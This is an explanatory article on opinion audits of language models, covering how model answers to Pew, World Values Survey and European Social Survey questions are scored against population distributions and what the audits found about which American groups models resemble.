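# Whose opinions language models express: what large-scale opinion audits found and how they measured it

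## Comparing a language model's answers with a population's

An opinion audit puts survey questions to a language model and compares its answers with those of human groups. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People ask chatbots about subjects such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty, where there is no correct answer to check a reply against. But pollsters have recorded for decades how people answer questions like these. The audits, which began to appear in 2023, take their questions and the human answers from those polls.

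One question in the cross-national surveys asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. About 41.2 percent of the Americans who answered chose the strong economy, compared with 48.7 percent of respondents in Turkey and 83.1 percent in Russia. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put the same question to a model built by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. The model gave the strong economy a probability of 1.35 percent.

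An audit compares the share of people who chose each option with the share of the model's probability that falls on it. Each set of shares is called an answer distribution, and the people are called the reference population. On this question, the model is 40 points away from Americans and 82 from Russians. An audit repeats the comparison over hundreds or thousands of questions and averages the results into an alignment score between 0 and 1 (the next section gives the formulas). "Alignment" here means agreement with a group's answers, and a high score is not evidence that a model is safe or good.

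### How one model comes to have a distribution

In a survey, each person picks one answer, and counting the answers gives the share of respondents who chose each option. A language model's shares come from probabilities instead. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, the first large audit, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) wrote out each survey question with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter. They ignored all other tokens and rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to one.

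The comparison therefore treats the probabilities a model assigns to answers as if they were shares of a population. This convention sets a demanding standard. Suppose 55 percent of a group favours a law and 45 percent opposes it. A model that always answers "favour" gives the group's modal (most common) answer but misses its distribution by 45 percentage points. To match the distribution, the model would have to answer "oppose" 45 percent of the time.

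Whether a model spreads its answers like this depends heavily on how its developer trained it. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate base models, describes the usual stages of training. A base model has been through only the first stage, pre-training, in which it learns to give high probability to the token that comes next in a large body of text. If six in ten similar passages continue one way and four in ten another, a base model does best by predicting 60% and 40%, so its training favours a spread.

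Developers then train most base models further, on examples of instructions with good responses and on human judgements of which of two responses is better. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind a chatbot. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the training on human judgements as teaching the model to maximise a reward. Such a reward favours the best-rated answer, no matter how many people would have given a different one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of the method, reports that raters agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, even though the company had screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups.

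*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how instruction tuning changes the spread of a model's answers. One experiment computed the difference between the parameters of the tuned and base versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, and added it to the base model in steps. The gap between the model's answers and a target distribution, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap), grew at every step, from 0.198 for the base model to 0.291 with half the difference added and 0.459 with all of it. But when asked to write a list of twenty answers at once, an instruction-tuned model came within 0.10 of the target on all five tasks. Lopsided answers from a chatbot therefore do not prove that the model lacks information about how people divide, since collecting answers one at a time may be a poor way to get at that information.

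### The surveys as instruments

The figures for the population are also estimates. Their quality depends on using a probability sample, in which people are invited at random and every member of the population has a known chance of being invited. A group of volunteers is not a probability sample. According to the University of Michigan's guidelines for cross-national surveys, the risk of bias without a probability sample is very high and cannot be measured.

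Even a good sample needs survey weights, which make some respondents count for more than others. Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of a country, but the pollster deliberately makes it 20 percent of the sample. If 70 percent of the minority and 40 percent of everyone else say yes, the unweighted share saying yes is 46 percent, and weighting each group to its true share of the population lowers that to 43 percent. Santurkar and colleagues applied the pollster's weights when they calculated the distributions of human answers.

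Most audits draw on four surveys. The American Trends Panel is a group of about 10,000 US adults who answer surveys repeatedly. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, Pew has recruited them since 2018 by writing to random addresses from the postal service's list and asking the adult with the next birthday to take part. Pew also runs the Global Attitudes surveys abroad. Pew Research Center's *International Surveys* describes national probability samples, usually of at least 1,000 adults, whom interviewers reach by telephone or at home.

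According to Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*, the survey has run in waves since 1981 and has covered over 120 countries. Its wide coverage comes with looser sampling. According to a World Values Survey brochure, it uses random probability samples only "where possible". The European Social Survey has questioned people aged 15 and over every two years since 2002, and 39 countries have taken part at least once. European Social Survey's *Prospectus* (2024) sets a target of at least 1,500 effective respondents per country, fewer in small ones, and describes a planned move from interviews at home to self-completed questionnaires. The move may change some answers, since people do not always tell an interviewer what they would write on a form.

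Sampling error and nonresponse can both make a figure from such a survey inaccurate. Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* reports that a March 2026 Pew survey had 3,507 respondents and a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.9 points. Of the panel members Pew approached, 87 percent answered. The response rate was 3 percent when counting everyone who had ignored the original invitation or had since left the panel. Weighting corrects for the missing people only to the extent that they resemble respondents of the same age, education and so on.

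None of this could produce a gap of 40 points, but it matters more for small groups. A group that makes up 2 percent of a 2,500-person poll has only 50 members, which gives a sampling error of about 14 points either way. Such errors do not cancel out when an audit averages distances over many questions, and on average they can only make the group look further from the model than it is.

Many survey questions use an ordered scale, often called a Likert scale, such as "agree strongly, agree, disagree, strongly disagree". Santurkar and colleagues argue that a comparison should account for this order. If every human answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all", but a measure that only checks whether the answers are identical would score both as equally wrong. "Refused" has no place on such a scale, so the researchers left refusals out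 of the score and compared them separately.

The model also doesn't get quite the same questionnaire that people did. People answer survey questions in sequence, and Pew warns that earlier questions can affect later answers, but the model gets each question alone. Santurkar and colleagues had to rewrite questions that referred back to earlier ones, and they dropped those whose wording depended on a previous answer.

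### From political quizzes to populations

The earliest political tests of ChatGPT used voting guides and quizzes. In January 2023, weeks after the chatbot's release, *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023) reported its answers to three of them. Two were the German Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer, websites that match voters with parties based on their views. The third was the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis. On the voting guides, ChatGPT's answers were closest to the Greens in both countries. In Germany, its agreement score was 72.4 percent with the Greens and 38.2 percent with the party the study labels Nationalists.

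These scores compare a chatbot with party programmes. To compare it with voters, Hartmann and colleagues divided each German party's score by the sum of all six and set the resulting shares against the 2021 election results. ChatGPT then appeared to favour the Socialists by 13.7 points more than the electorate did. Most of that gap is an artefact of the calculation. A chatbot that agreed equally with all six parties would give each a share of nearly 17 percent. Since the Socialists won about 5 percent of the vote, that chatbot would appear to favour them by more than 11 points. The ranking of the parties does not depend on this step and still holds, but the size of the gap is not a sound measure of the difference between ChatGPT and the German public.

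Later work used a wider range of quizzes. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) reports 11 tests on 24 conversational models. But quiz scores alone do not compare a model with a population. The designer of a quiz decides where the centre lies, and a score of "left" does not show how many people are further left. *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025) instead compares ChatGPT with survey respondents. The study asked ChatGPT to place itself on a left-right scale and answer 16 questions on political economy, then looked up where European Social Survey respondents with similar answers had placed themselves. ChatGPT's answers matched those of people who had placed themselves further left than it had.

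In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues used 1,498 questions from 15 American Trends Panel polls to compare nine models' answers with those of the US public and 60 groups within it, defined by age, religion, income, party and other traits. Later that year, Durmus and colleagues used 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey to make comparisons with countries instead of demographic groups.

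Comparing a model's answers with a population's does not fix every problem with the quizzes, because an average over many questions can still mislead. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the chatbot Grok looked moderate overall in political conversations because its conservative responses on national security offset its liberal ones on social justice.

### Reflecting opinions and holding them

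When users ask ChatGPT about its politics, it replies that it has no political views. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) discusses this reply alongside the many tests that find a left lean in its answers. The two are compatible because an audit measures patterns in outputs, which can exist with or without an underlying belief. Santurkar and colleagues use "LM opinions" as shorthand and state in a footnote that they do not take models to have opinions of their own. They think models reflect the opinions of the people involved in making them.

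In an audit, a model's "opinion" is the distribution of its answers over the listed options under one particular prompt. For example, one question in the dataset of Santurkar and colleagues asks how well the words "physically strong" describe the respondent. A model can match the American distribution on this question exactly, but it would be odd to say that it had represented anyone's view. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that nobody designed these surveys for language models, so their validity as a measure of models is limited. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether a lean in multiple-choice answers carries over to ordinary conversation.

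A high score means that a model "reflects" a group's opinions only in the sense that its answers resemble the group's. The group's members may not have written the training text or rated the responses. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that some OpenAI models agreed most with the kinds of people who had worked as the company's raters, but they did not infer a cause because the data and raters behind the commercial models were not public.

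### Whether a model should match a population

Representativeness is a model's alignment score when it is given only the survey question, with no instruction about whom to speak for. There is a case for wanting more of it. Durmus and colleagues worry that a model that favours some groups' opinions could promote a dominant worldview and make people's beliefs more alike. But Santurkar and colleagues call their audit a probe for finding out whom a model fits badly, and "*not* [...] a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized".

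One of their reasons is that populations hold some views, including racist ones, that nobody should want a model to copy. Another is that a single set of answers can't match two groups that disagree. Suppose 80 percent of one party and 20 percent of the other would permit something. A model that puts 50 percent on "permit" misses each party by 30 points, and a model that matches one party exactly misses the other by 60. The two misses always add up to at least 60 points. The model could match both parties only by answering as a member of each in turn, on request.

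A chatbot could in principle match a single population, such as all US adults, but it would behave strangely. Asked about democracy and the economy, it would give one answer to a randomly chosen 41 percent of its users and the opposite answer to the rest. A chatbot that laid out both sides and declined to choose would get no credit, because the score excludes refusals. In a policy brief on the audit, Santurkar and colleagues say they did not explore whether, or when, people should want models to align with human opinions. Durmus and colleagues likewise make no claim about the ideal level of representation. Other goals are possible. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) ties neutrality to people's approval of a response, and a response could win approval on both sides without matching the answers of either.

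## How an answer becomes an alignment score

To produce an alignment score, auditors choose survey questions, turn them into prompts, get answers from the model, decide how to treat refusals, measure the distance from the human answers and average over the questions. Each of these steps can change the score. Most examples below come from three audits. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues read probabilities directly from the models. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) instead used written answers to compare ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey.

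### Questions and prompts

The final average usually gives every question the same weight, so topics with more questions count for more. OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built from 15 Pew polls, has 73 questions on guns and 4 on abortion, because Pew had devoted one of the polls to guns. A model's answers on guns therefore affect its score about 18 times as much as its answers on abortion.

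Auditors can also select questions on which people disagree. To test steering (asking a model to answer as a member of a group), Santurkar and colleagues picked 500 questions that often divide the groups, so a score on those 500 is not comparable with a score on all 1,498. Wightman and colleagues used 47 questions on values and opinions. Twenty-one of them describe a fictional person, such as someone who wants to be rich, and ask how similar the respondent is to that person.

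The prompts differ too. Santurkar and colleagues ended each prompt with the word "Answer:" to make a letter a natural next token. Durmus and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply for it: "If had to select one of the options, my answer would be (". Almost anything except a letter would be odd after that opening bracket. Wightman and colleagues asked for a whole number on a scale with labelled ends, but accepted whatever the model wrote and used rules to extract the number from longer replies. The researchers checked 127 of these replies by hand and found that the rules had classified 97.6 percent correctly.

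### Reading the answer from probabilities

Rescaling the letters' probabilities can change them a lot. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 12, 9, 6 and 3 percent, and the other 70 percent goes to tokens that are not answers, such as a line break or the word "I". Dividing each letter's probability by their 30 percent total gives an answer distribution of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent.

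The rescaled figures describe how the model would answer if it answered with a letter, so they are less informative when that is unlikely. Santurkar and colleagues found that the letters together received at least 30 percent of the probability on average, and much more in models trained on human feedback. Even when the total is high, the letter may not match what the model would write in a full reply, a problem discussed in a later section.

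The method also requires access to the probabilities. Anyone can download an open-weight model and read the probability of every token. For a commercial model, the developer decides how many probabilities its API (the interface programs use to query the model) will return. Santurkar and colleagues could get the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens from OpenAI and the 10 most likely from the developer AI21 Labs. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner could get only the top 5 from OpenAI for *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023). *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) reports a limit of 20 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and used repeated sampling instead for GPT-5.

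If an answer letter is missing from the returned list of tokens, the auditor has to estimate its probability. Santurkar and colleagues used the smallest probability on the list or the total probability of all unlisted tokens, whichever was lower. For example, if the listed tokens add up to 97 percent, leaving 3 percent, and the least likely of them has 0.2 percent, the missing letter gets 0.2 percent. That is the highest probability it could have, since a more likely token would have made the list. The error is negligible when the list has 100 tokens, but it can matter when there are only 5.

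Another obstacle is that many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The first token after the prompt is then part of the reasoning, so its probability reveals little about the final choice.

### Sampling instead

An auditor who can't see the model's probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers. The auditor can usually set the temperature, which controls how much the model's choices vary. At a temperature of 1, the counts approach the model's own probabilities with more repetitions. Lower temperatures make the likelier answers more frequent, so at 0.7 a split of 60 to 40 becomes about 64 to 36.

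Small samples can distort the result. One method in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) samples five answers at a temperature of 0.7. Five answers can only give shares in multiples of 20 percent, and for a model evenly divided between two options, the standard error is 22 percentage points. With 20 answers, it is still 11 points. Another method in the same study rewords the prompt for each call. The spread of answers then reflects both the model's uncertainty about the answer and its sensitivity to wording, and the counts alone don't show how much comes from each.

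Wightman and colleagues made 20 calls per question and kept only the most common answer. This reduces noise, but it also discards how much the answers varied. A model that answers "agree" 11 times and "disagree" 9 times is recorded the same way as one that answers "agree" every time. This affects some models more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in every call on 77 percent of the questions, while DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15 percent.

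### Asking the model to describe the distribution

A third method is to ask the model for a verbalised distribution, in which it writes a percentage for each answer, for example "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared this method with letter probabilities and with a string of 30 sampled answers that the model writes in one go. They first told the model the probability that a biased coin would land heads. The letter probabilities for heads and tails were still far from that figure, while the written percentages and the 30-answer strings came much closer.

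The researchers then asked five models to reproduce the opinions of named groups, such as Democrats, on political questions, cross-national questions and questions about which books people would read. They measured the error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Verbalised distributions had average errors between 0.226 and 0.291, depending on the model. The 30-answer strings had errors between 0.278 and 0.328. Some of that error is unavoidable, because even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would be off by 0.115. Raw letter probabilities had the largest errors, between 0.455 and 0.550. That is worse than the 0.363 from giving every option equal probability, which requires no knowledge of any group.

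Later work mostly agrees. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models come closer to human distributions when asked to describe the distribution than when sampled repeatedly. Models built to imitate human behaviour tend to show the reverse. Centaur-70B, for example, ranked second when sampled and last when asked for percentages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses verbalised distributions to compare countries, citing the results of Meister and colleagues as the reason.

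Verbalised distributions have a lower error and are better suited to testing how well a model can estimate a group's opinions, but they may not show which way a chatbot's own answers lean by default. Someone who knows that 60 percent of a country opposes a law may still support it, and their estimate of the 60 percent would not reveal that. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models. In its experiments, verbalised distributions matched the shape of human opinion better, while letter probabilities reflected the answers the model would actually give. An auditor measuring a chatbot's default lean needs those answers, even if their spread is a poor match for a population's.

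### Refusals and "don't know"

The audit by Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the score. "Refused" made up 1.5 percent of people's answers. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, assigned it 2.0 percent of the total probability on the answer letters, and the base models assigned it between 13 and 21 percent. The higher shares probably do not show reluctance, because a model choosing at random among five letters would pick "Refused" 20 percent of the time.

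Options such as "neither" or "about the same" are harder to place when they come at the end of the list. Santurkar and colleagues gave them the average position of the other options, so "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad" become 1, 2 and 1.5. This is sensible, but it doesn't fit their formula well, because the formula divides the distance by the number of options minus one. In this example it divides by 2, although no two answers are more than 1 apart, so taken literally it can't give a score below 0.5.

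Durmus and colleagues, by contrast, list "DK/Refused" (don't know or refused) as an ordinary option in several of their example questions, and their formula covers every listed option. Suppose 10 percent of a country's respondents chose "DK/Refused", and a model never did but matched the other 90 percent in exact proportion. The formula, which the next part explains, would give this model about 0.77 rather than 1, entirely because of respondents who expressed no view.

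In the audit by Wightman and colleagues, models could refuse in their own words. Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an invalid answer in 20.8 percent of its calls, compared with 0.8 percent for Mistral Large. To compare all ten models on the same questions, the researchers dropped any question that at least one model had refused in all 20 calls. That removed 8 of the 53 question wordings, including one about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment and one that asks respondents to place themselves between left and right. One model's refusals can therefore remove a question for the other nine, and controversial questions are the most likely to be removed. Dropping the questions had a modest effect on the scores. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.607 to 0.581, while Claude Opus 4.7's barely changed.

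### Three distance formulas

Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10 percent of the probability by two options costs as much as moving 20 percent by one. For a question with $N$ ordered options, the score is

$$1 - \frac{W(P,Q)}{N-1}, \qquad W(P,Q) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left| F_P(k) - F_Q(k) \right|$$

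where $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ is the model's, and $F_P(k)$ is the share of people who chose option $k$ or an earlier one. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, when all the people are at one end of the scale and the model is at the other, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

This formula accounts for the order of the options but assumes they are equally spaced, so the step from "strongly agree" to "agree" counts as much as the step from "agree" to "disagree", though only the second changes sides. The formula also requires options that have an order. Most of the census questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied have options with no natural order, so they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead.

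The Jensen-Shannon distance, which Durmus and colleagues use, is built from that divergence. It compares both distributions with the average of the two. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the human and model shares for option $i$, and $m_i$ is halfway between them, the score is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

An option that nobody chose adds zero to the sum for that distribution. The score is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no option in common. The formula ignores the order of the options, so it works for any list of them. But on an ordered scale, a nearby answer can lower the score as much as one from the opposite end. Santurkar and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem.

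Durmus and colleagues do not state which logarithm base they used. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the lowest possible score is 0.17. The base does not affect the ranking of models or countries, but it does affect whether a particular score looks high.

Wightman and colleagues do not compare distributions at all. They compare the model's majority answer, $a_m$, with the answer of each respondent, $a_p$:

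$$1 - \frac{|a_p - a_m|}{R}$$

The researchers average this over questions to get a score for each person, and then over people to get a score for a group. The individual scores let them test how much of the variation in alignment a person's country, education or religion explains. But the formula ignores variation in the model's answers, and like the Wasserstein score it assumes that the answer options are equally spaced.

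The main text defines the divisor $R$ as the number of answer options, but the appendix defines it as the scale range. On a scale from 1 to 5, the worst possible score is 0.2 if $R$ is 5 and 0 if $R$ is 4. Because the survey mixes scales of different lengths, the choice of $R$ also slightly changes each question's weight.

After averaging, none of these scores shows the direction of a disagreement. If a population is evenly split, a model that always agrees and a model that always disagrees get the same score. Auditors can infer which way a model leans only by comparing its scores for different groups, such as Democrats and Republicans.

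Averaging also hides how opinions on different questions are related. Suppose half of a population supports both stricter gun laws and legal abortion, and the other half opposes both. A model that gives 50 percent to each side on each question gets a perfect score under either distribution formula, even if its answers on guns and abortion are unrelated.

### One question scored three ways

Suppose a question has four ordered options, and 40 percent of people choose option 1, 30 percent option 2, 20 percent option 3 and 10 percent option 4. One model always chooses option 1 and another always chooses option 2. A uniform guesser chooses each option 25 percent of the time.

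The Wasserstein score compares cumulative shares, which are 40, 70 and 90 percent for the humans. For the model that always chooses option 1, all three are 100 percent. The gaps are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.0, so the score is 1 − 1.0/3, or 0.67. For the model that always chooses option 2, the gaps are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score is 0.73. The guesser's gaps are 0.15, 0.2 and 0.15, and it scores 0.83.

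The Jensen-Shannon score uses the average of the human distribution and the model's distribution. For the model that always chooses option 1, this average is 70, 15, 10 and 5 percent. The expression under the square root is then 0.396, so the distance is 0.63 and the score is 0.37. The same calculation gives 0.30 for the model that always chooses option 2 and 0.80 for the guesser.

The table adds the person-by-person score, which uses the scale range of 3 as its divisor. It also adds a model that copies the human shares exactly. For the guesser and the copying model, the person-by-person score is the average they would get if the audit took a single random answer from each.

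| Model | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | Person by person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always option 1 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Always option 2 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Uniform guesser | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Exact copy of the human shares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The two models that each always give a single answer rank in opposite order in the Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon columns. Among such models, the one that gives the most common answer, here option 1, has the highest Jensen-Shannon score. The one that gives the median answer, here option 2, has the highest Wasserstein score. The median is the answer of the person in the middle if everyone lined up in order of their answers. Both rankings are valid, but reporting only one score means choosing for readers between agreement with the largest group, which Jensen-Shannon favors, and closeness to everyone, which Wasserstein favors.

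The person-by-person column matches the Wasserstein column for models that always give one answer, because the Wasserstein distance is then the average distance between the model's answer and each person's. The columns differ once a model varies its answers. A model that exactly reproduces the human shares gets a perfect score from both distribution formulas, but it scores worse person by person than a model that always gives the median answer. A high score under Wightman and colleagues' method therefore means that a model's answers are close to the middle of a group's opinion. It does not measure whether the model reproduces the group's disagreements.

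The distribution formulas, by contrast, penalise decisive models heavily. On this question, a model that always gives the same answer can score at most 0.73 by Wasserstein and 0.37 by Jensen-Shannon, whichever option it picks. The guesser scores higher on both without any information about the question. Santurkar and colleagues found this decisiveness in a real model, text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option.

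A low score can mean that a model favours unpopular answers, or that it favours popular ones too strongly. To separate the two, Santurkar and colleagues also compared models with a sharpened version of each group's opinion, which puts nearly all the weight on the group's most common answer. Meister and colleagues instead flattened the probabilities that models assigned to the answer letters, which never changes the option a model ranks first. Flattening cut GPT-4's average error from 0.550 to 0.273, so about half of the error came from overconfidence. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the error fell only from 0.495 to 0.469.

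### Baselines

A high score can come from guessing alone, as with the guesser's 0.83. The guesser's score also depends on the question. If 85 percent of people choose option 1, 10 percent choose option 2, 4 percent choose option 3 and 1 percent choose option 4, the guesser's Wasserstein score falls to 0.57, and a model that always chooses option 1 gets 0.93. A baseline is therefore informative only if the auditor calculates it on the same questions, with the same formula and for the same population as the model's score.

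"Random" can also mean two things. Santurkar and colleagues describe a baseline that picks one option at random for each question and always gives that answer. In the worked example, this baseline would average 0.58 by Wasserstein, while the guesser that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.83, so a model could easily score above the first and below the second. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the even spread. A later section covers their finding that many models' answers resemble it more than they resemble those of any human group.

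Another possible baseline puts all the probability on the modal human answer. Meister and colleagues report an average error of about 0.71 for it, but that figure is probably not on the same scale as the 0.363 they report for the uniform guesser. The total variation for the modal baseline is one minus the share of people who gave the modal answer, so an error of 0.71 would mean that this share averaged only 29 percent. On a four-option question, opinion would then be almost evenly divided, and the uniform guesser's error would be close to zero.

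For scores that compare individuals, a more useful baseline is a model that always answers at the middle of the scale. No respondent can be more than half the scale away from it, so it never scores below 0.5 when distances are divided by the scale's range. It also scores higher for groups whose members avoid the ends of the scale, although it expresses no opinion. Wightman and colleagues calculated this baseline for each social group and concluded that avoiding the ends of the scale does not explain their main findings, though it may contribute to some groups' scores.

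The main text names Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large as models that tend to answer near the middle, and they had the two highest overall scores of the ten models, 0.745 and 0.708. The appendix names Claude Opus 4.6, which came third, instead of Opus 4.7. Part of the apparently better agreement with Europeans may just be a preference for the middle of the scale.

Alignment scores are easier to interpret when compared with scores for human groups. Santurkar and colleagues scored each of their 60 groups against the US public as a whole, and every group came closer to it than any model did. They also scored pairs of groups against each other on divisive topics. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. However, the party gap is based only on questions about climate change, while the models' scores are based on the whole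 dataset, including questions on which Americans hardly differ.

Random variation in the model's answers also adds noise to its score. Wightman and colleagues measured this with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation thousands of times on random resamples of the data. When they resampled only the survey respondents, the 95 percent interval for DeepSeek V4's overall score ran from 0.608 to 0.609. When they also resampled the model's 20 answers to each question, the interval ran from 0.594 to 0.650. They concluded that a specific score "does not carry much meaning". The differences between social groups and between countries stayed stable across the resamples, so they are a safer basis for conclusions than the scores themselves.

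## Which Americans the models agree with

The nine models that Santurkar and colleagues audited in 2023 date from 2020 to 2022, so their scores are out of date. Four were base models: ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs. The other five were instruction-tuned: text-ada-001 and text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 from OpenAI, and j1-grande-v2-beta from AI21 Labs. Later audits of US groups still use the study's questions and scoring method.

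All 60 demographic groups were closer in opinion to the American public than any of the nine models were. This is partly because each group's members are also part of the public, so they count on both sides of the comparison. But this overlap explains little for small groups such as Hindus, who barely affect the national figures and were still closer than the models.

Instruction-tuned models scored lower than base models. In a version of the audit that shuffled the answer options, the base models scored between 0.804 and 0.814 when compared with the whole public. AI21's tuned model scored 0.801, and OpenAI's four tuned models scored between 0.656 and 0.710.

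### How the closest groups changed with training

The table shows how closely the opinions of one base model and three tuned models matched those of some of the groups when the answer options were in their original order.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
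| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.766 | 0.716 |

All four base models came closest to moderates, people with incomes under $30,000 and people who had not finished high school. These groups may score well because their answers are spread more evenly over the options, a possibility covered in a later section. Text-davinci-003 came closest to liberals, people with incomes of $100,000 or more and postgraduates.

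Liberals were text-davinci-003's closest match, but it matched them less closely than davinci did. Its score was 0.053 lower than davinci's for liberals and 0.111 lower for very conservative people. The differences between groups are also modest. The 0.060 gap between liberals and very conservative people would be six percentage points on a question with two options.

Santurkar and colleagues describe OpenAI's tuned models as closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people, but only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 fit all three. Text-davinci-001 scored slightly higher with liberals than with conservatives, but it matched the poorest income group best. Text-ada-001, the smallest of the four, scored higher with conservatives (0.707) than with liberals (0.696), as the base models did.

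These comparisons also mix tuning with other changes. Text-davinci-003 descends from code-davinci-002, so it is not a tuned version of davinci. AI21's pair is a cleaner before-and-after comparison. J1-grande scored 0.797 with Republicans and 0.792 with Democrats, and its tuned version scored 0.776 and 0.795. The order of the parties changed, but both versions were closest to people on low incomes. However, AI21's descriptions leave open whether j1-grande had already had some instruction tuning.

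### Groups that scored low with most models

The study names four groups that all the models matched poorly: people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. The evidence is strongest for age. The oldest of the four age groups had the lowest or joint lowest score with eight of the nine models, and the lowest with all nine when the answer options were shuffled. Widowed people had the lowest or joint lowest score of the five marital groups in the results with eight models, but many widowed people are over 65, so this may be largely the same result.

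The evidence that the models agree less with Mormons is weaker. Davinci's agreement score was 0.769 with Mormons, 0.759 with atheists and 0.752 with Orthodox Christians. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.696 with Mormons and 0.694 with Protestants, the largest religious group in the country. Sampling error also tends to make small groups, such as Mormons and Orthodox Christians, look further from a model than they are.

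When Americans were grouped by how often they attend religious services, OpenAI's four tuned models all scored lowest with people who go more than once a week. All four base models scored slightly higher with that group than with people who never go.

### One answer where people give several

Text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on a single option. To find out whose answer it was choosing, Santurkar and colleagues compared its responses on contentious topics with the actual and sharpened opinions of each ideological group. Its responses resembled the sharpened opinions of liberals and moderates. For example, it assigned more than 99 percent probability to approving of Joe Biden.

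Comparing only the most common answers would have made this model look highly representative of Democrats, because it would have left out the Democrats who answered differently. Earlier political tests compared models with the dominant view on each side, so they could detect a model's political lean but not its failure to reflect disagreement within each side.

The model text-davinci-003 therefore scored low partly because its preferred answers were more often those of liberals than of conservatives, and partly because it gave them more uniformly than any group of Americans does.

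### Consistency across topics

A model's answers could be closer to liberals' on average but closer to conservatives' on some topics. To measure this, Santurkar and colleagues found, for each trait, such as income, the group whose answers were closest to the model's on average across topics. Consistency is the share of topics on which that group is also the closest, averaged over the traits. A model that was closest to the same group on every topic, for every trait, would score 1.

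The scores ranged from 0.388 for text-ada-001 to 0.622 for ada, with text-davinci-003 at 0.575. Despite their general lean, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on religion. The dataset has only 12 questions on religion, so the evidence for this exception is limited.

A score near 0.4 is somewhat above what chance would produce. The study's twelve traits have between 2 and 12 groups each. If the closest group were chosen at random for each topic, and all traits counted equally, the expected score would be about 0.24. The measure also doesn't account for the margin between groups. Text-ada-001 scored 0.706 with both men and women, so a tiny difference on one topic could decide which of them counted as its closest group. Near ties like this probably explain some of the apparent inconsistency.

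### Which patterns hold in later models

The political lean persisted in a later OpenAI model. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) repeated the audit on GPT-4.1, from April 2025, using 1,506 questions from the same 15 polls. They read the probabilities of the answer letters and named no group in the prompt. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans, a difference of 0.047, which is slightly larger than the 0.039 for text-davinci-003. By ideology, it scored 0.717 with liberals and 0.660 with conservatives.

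GPT-4.1's score with all Americans was 0.688, so more than two years of progress in model capabilities had brought no obvious improvement in this kind of agreement. But the human answers in both audits date from 2017 to 2021. Some of GPT-4.1's distance from them may come from changes in Americans' opinions since then, and neither audit can separate that from a lean in the model.

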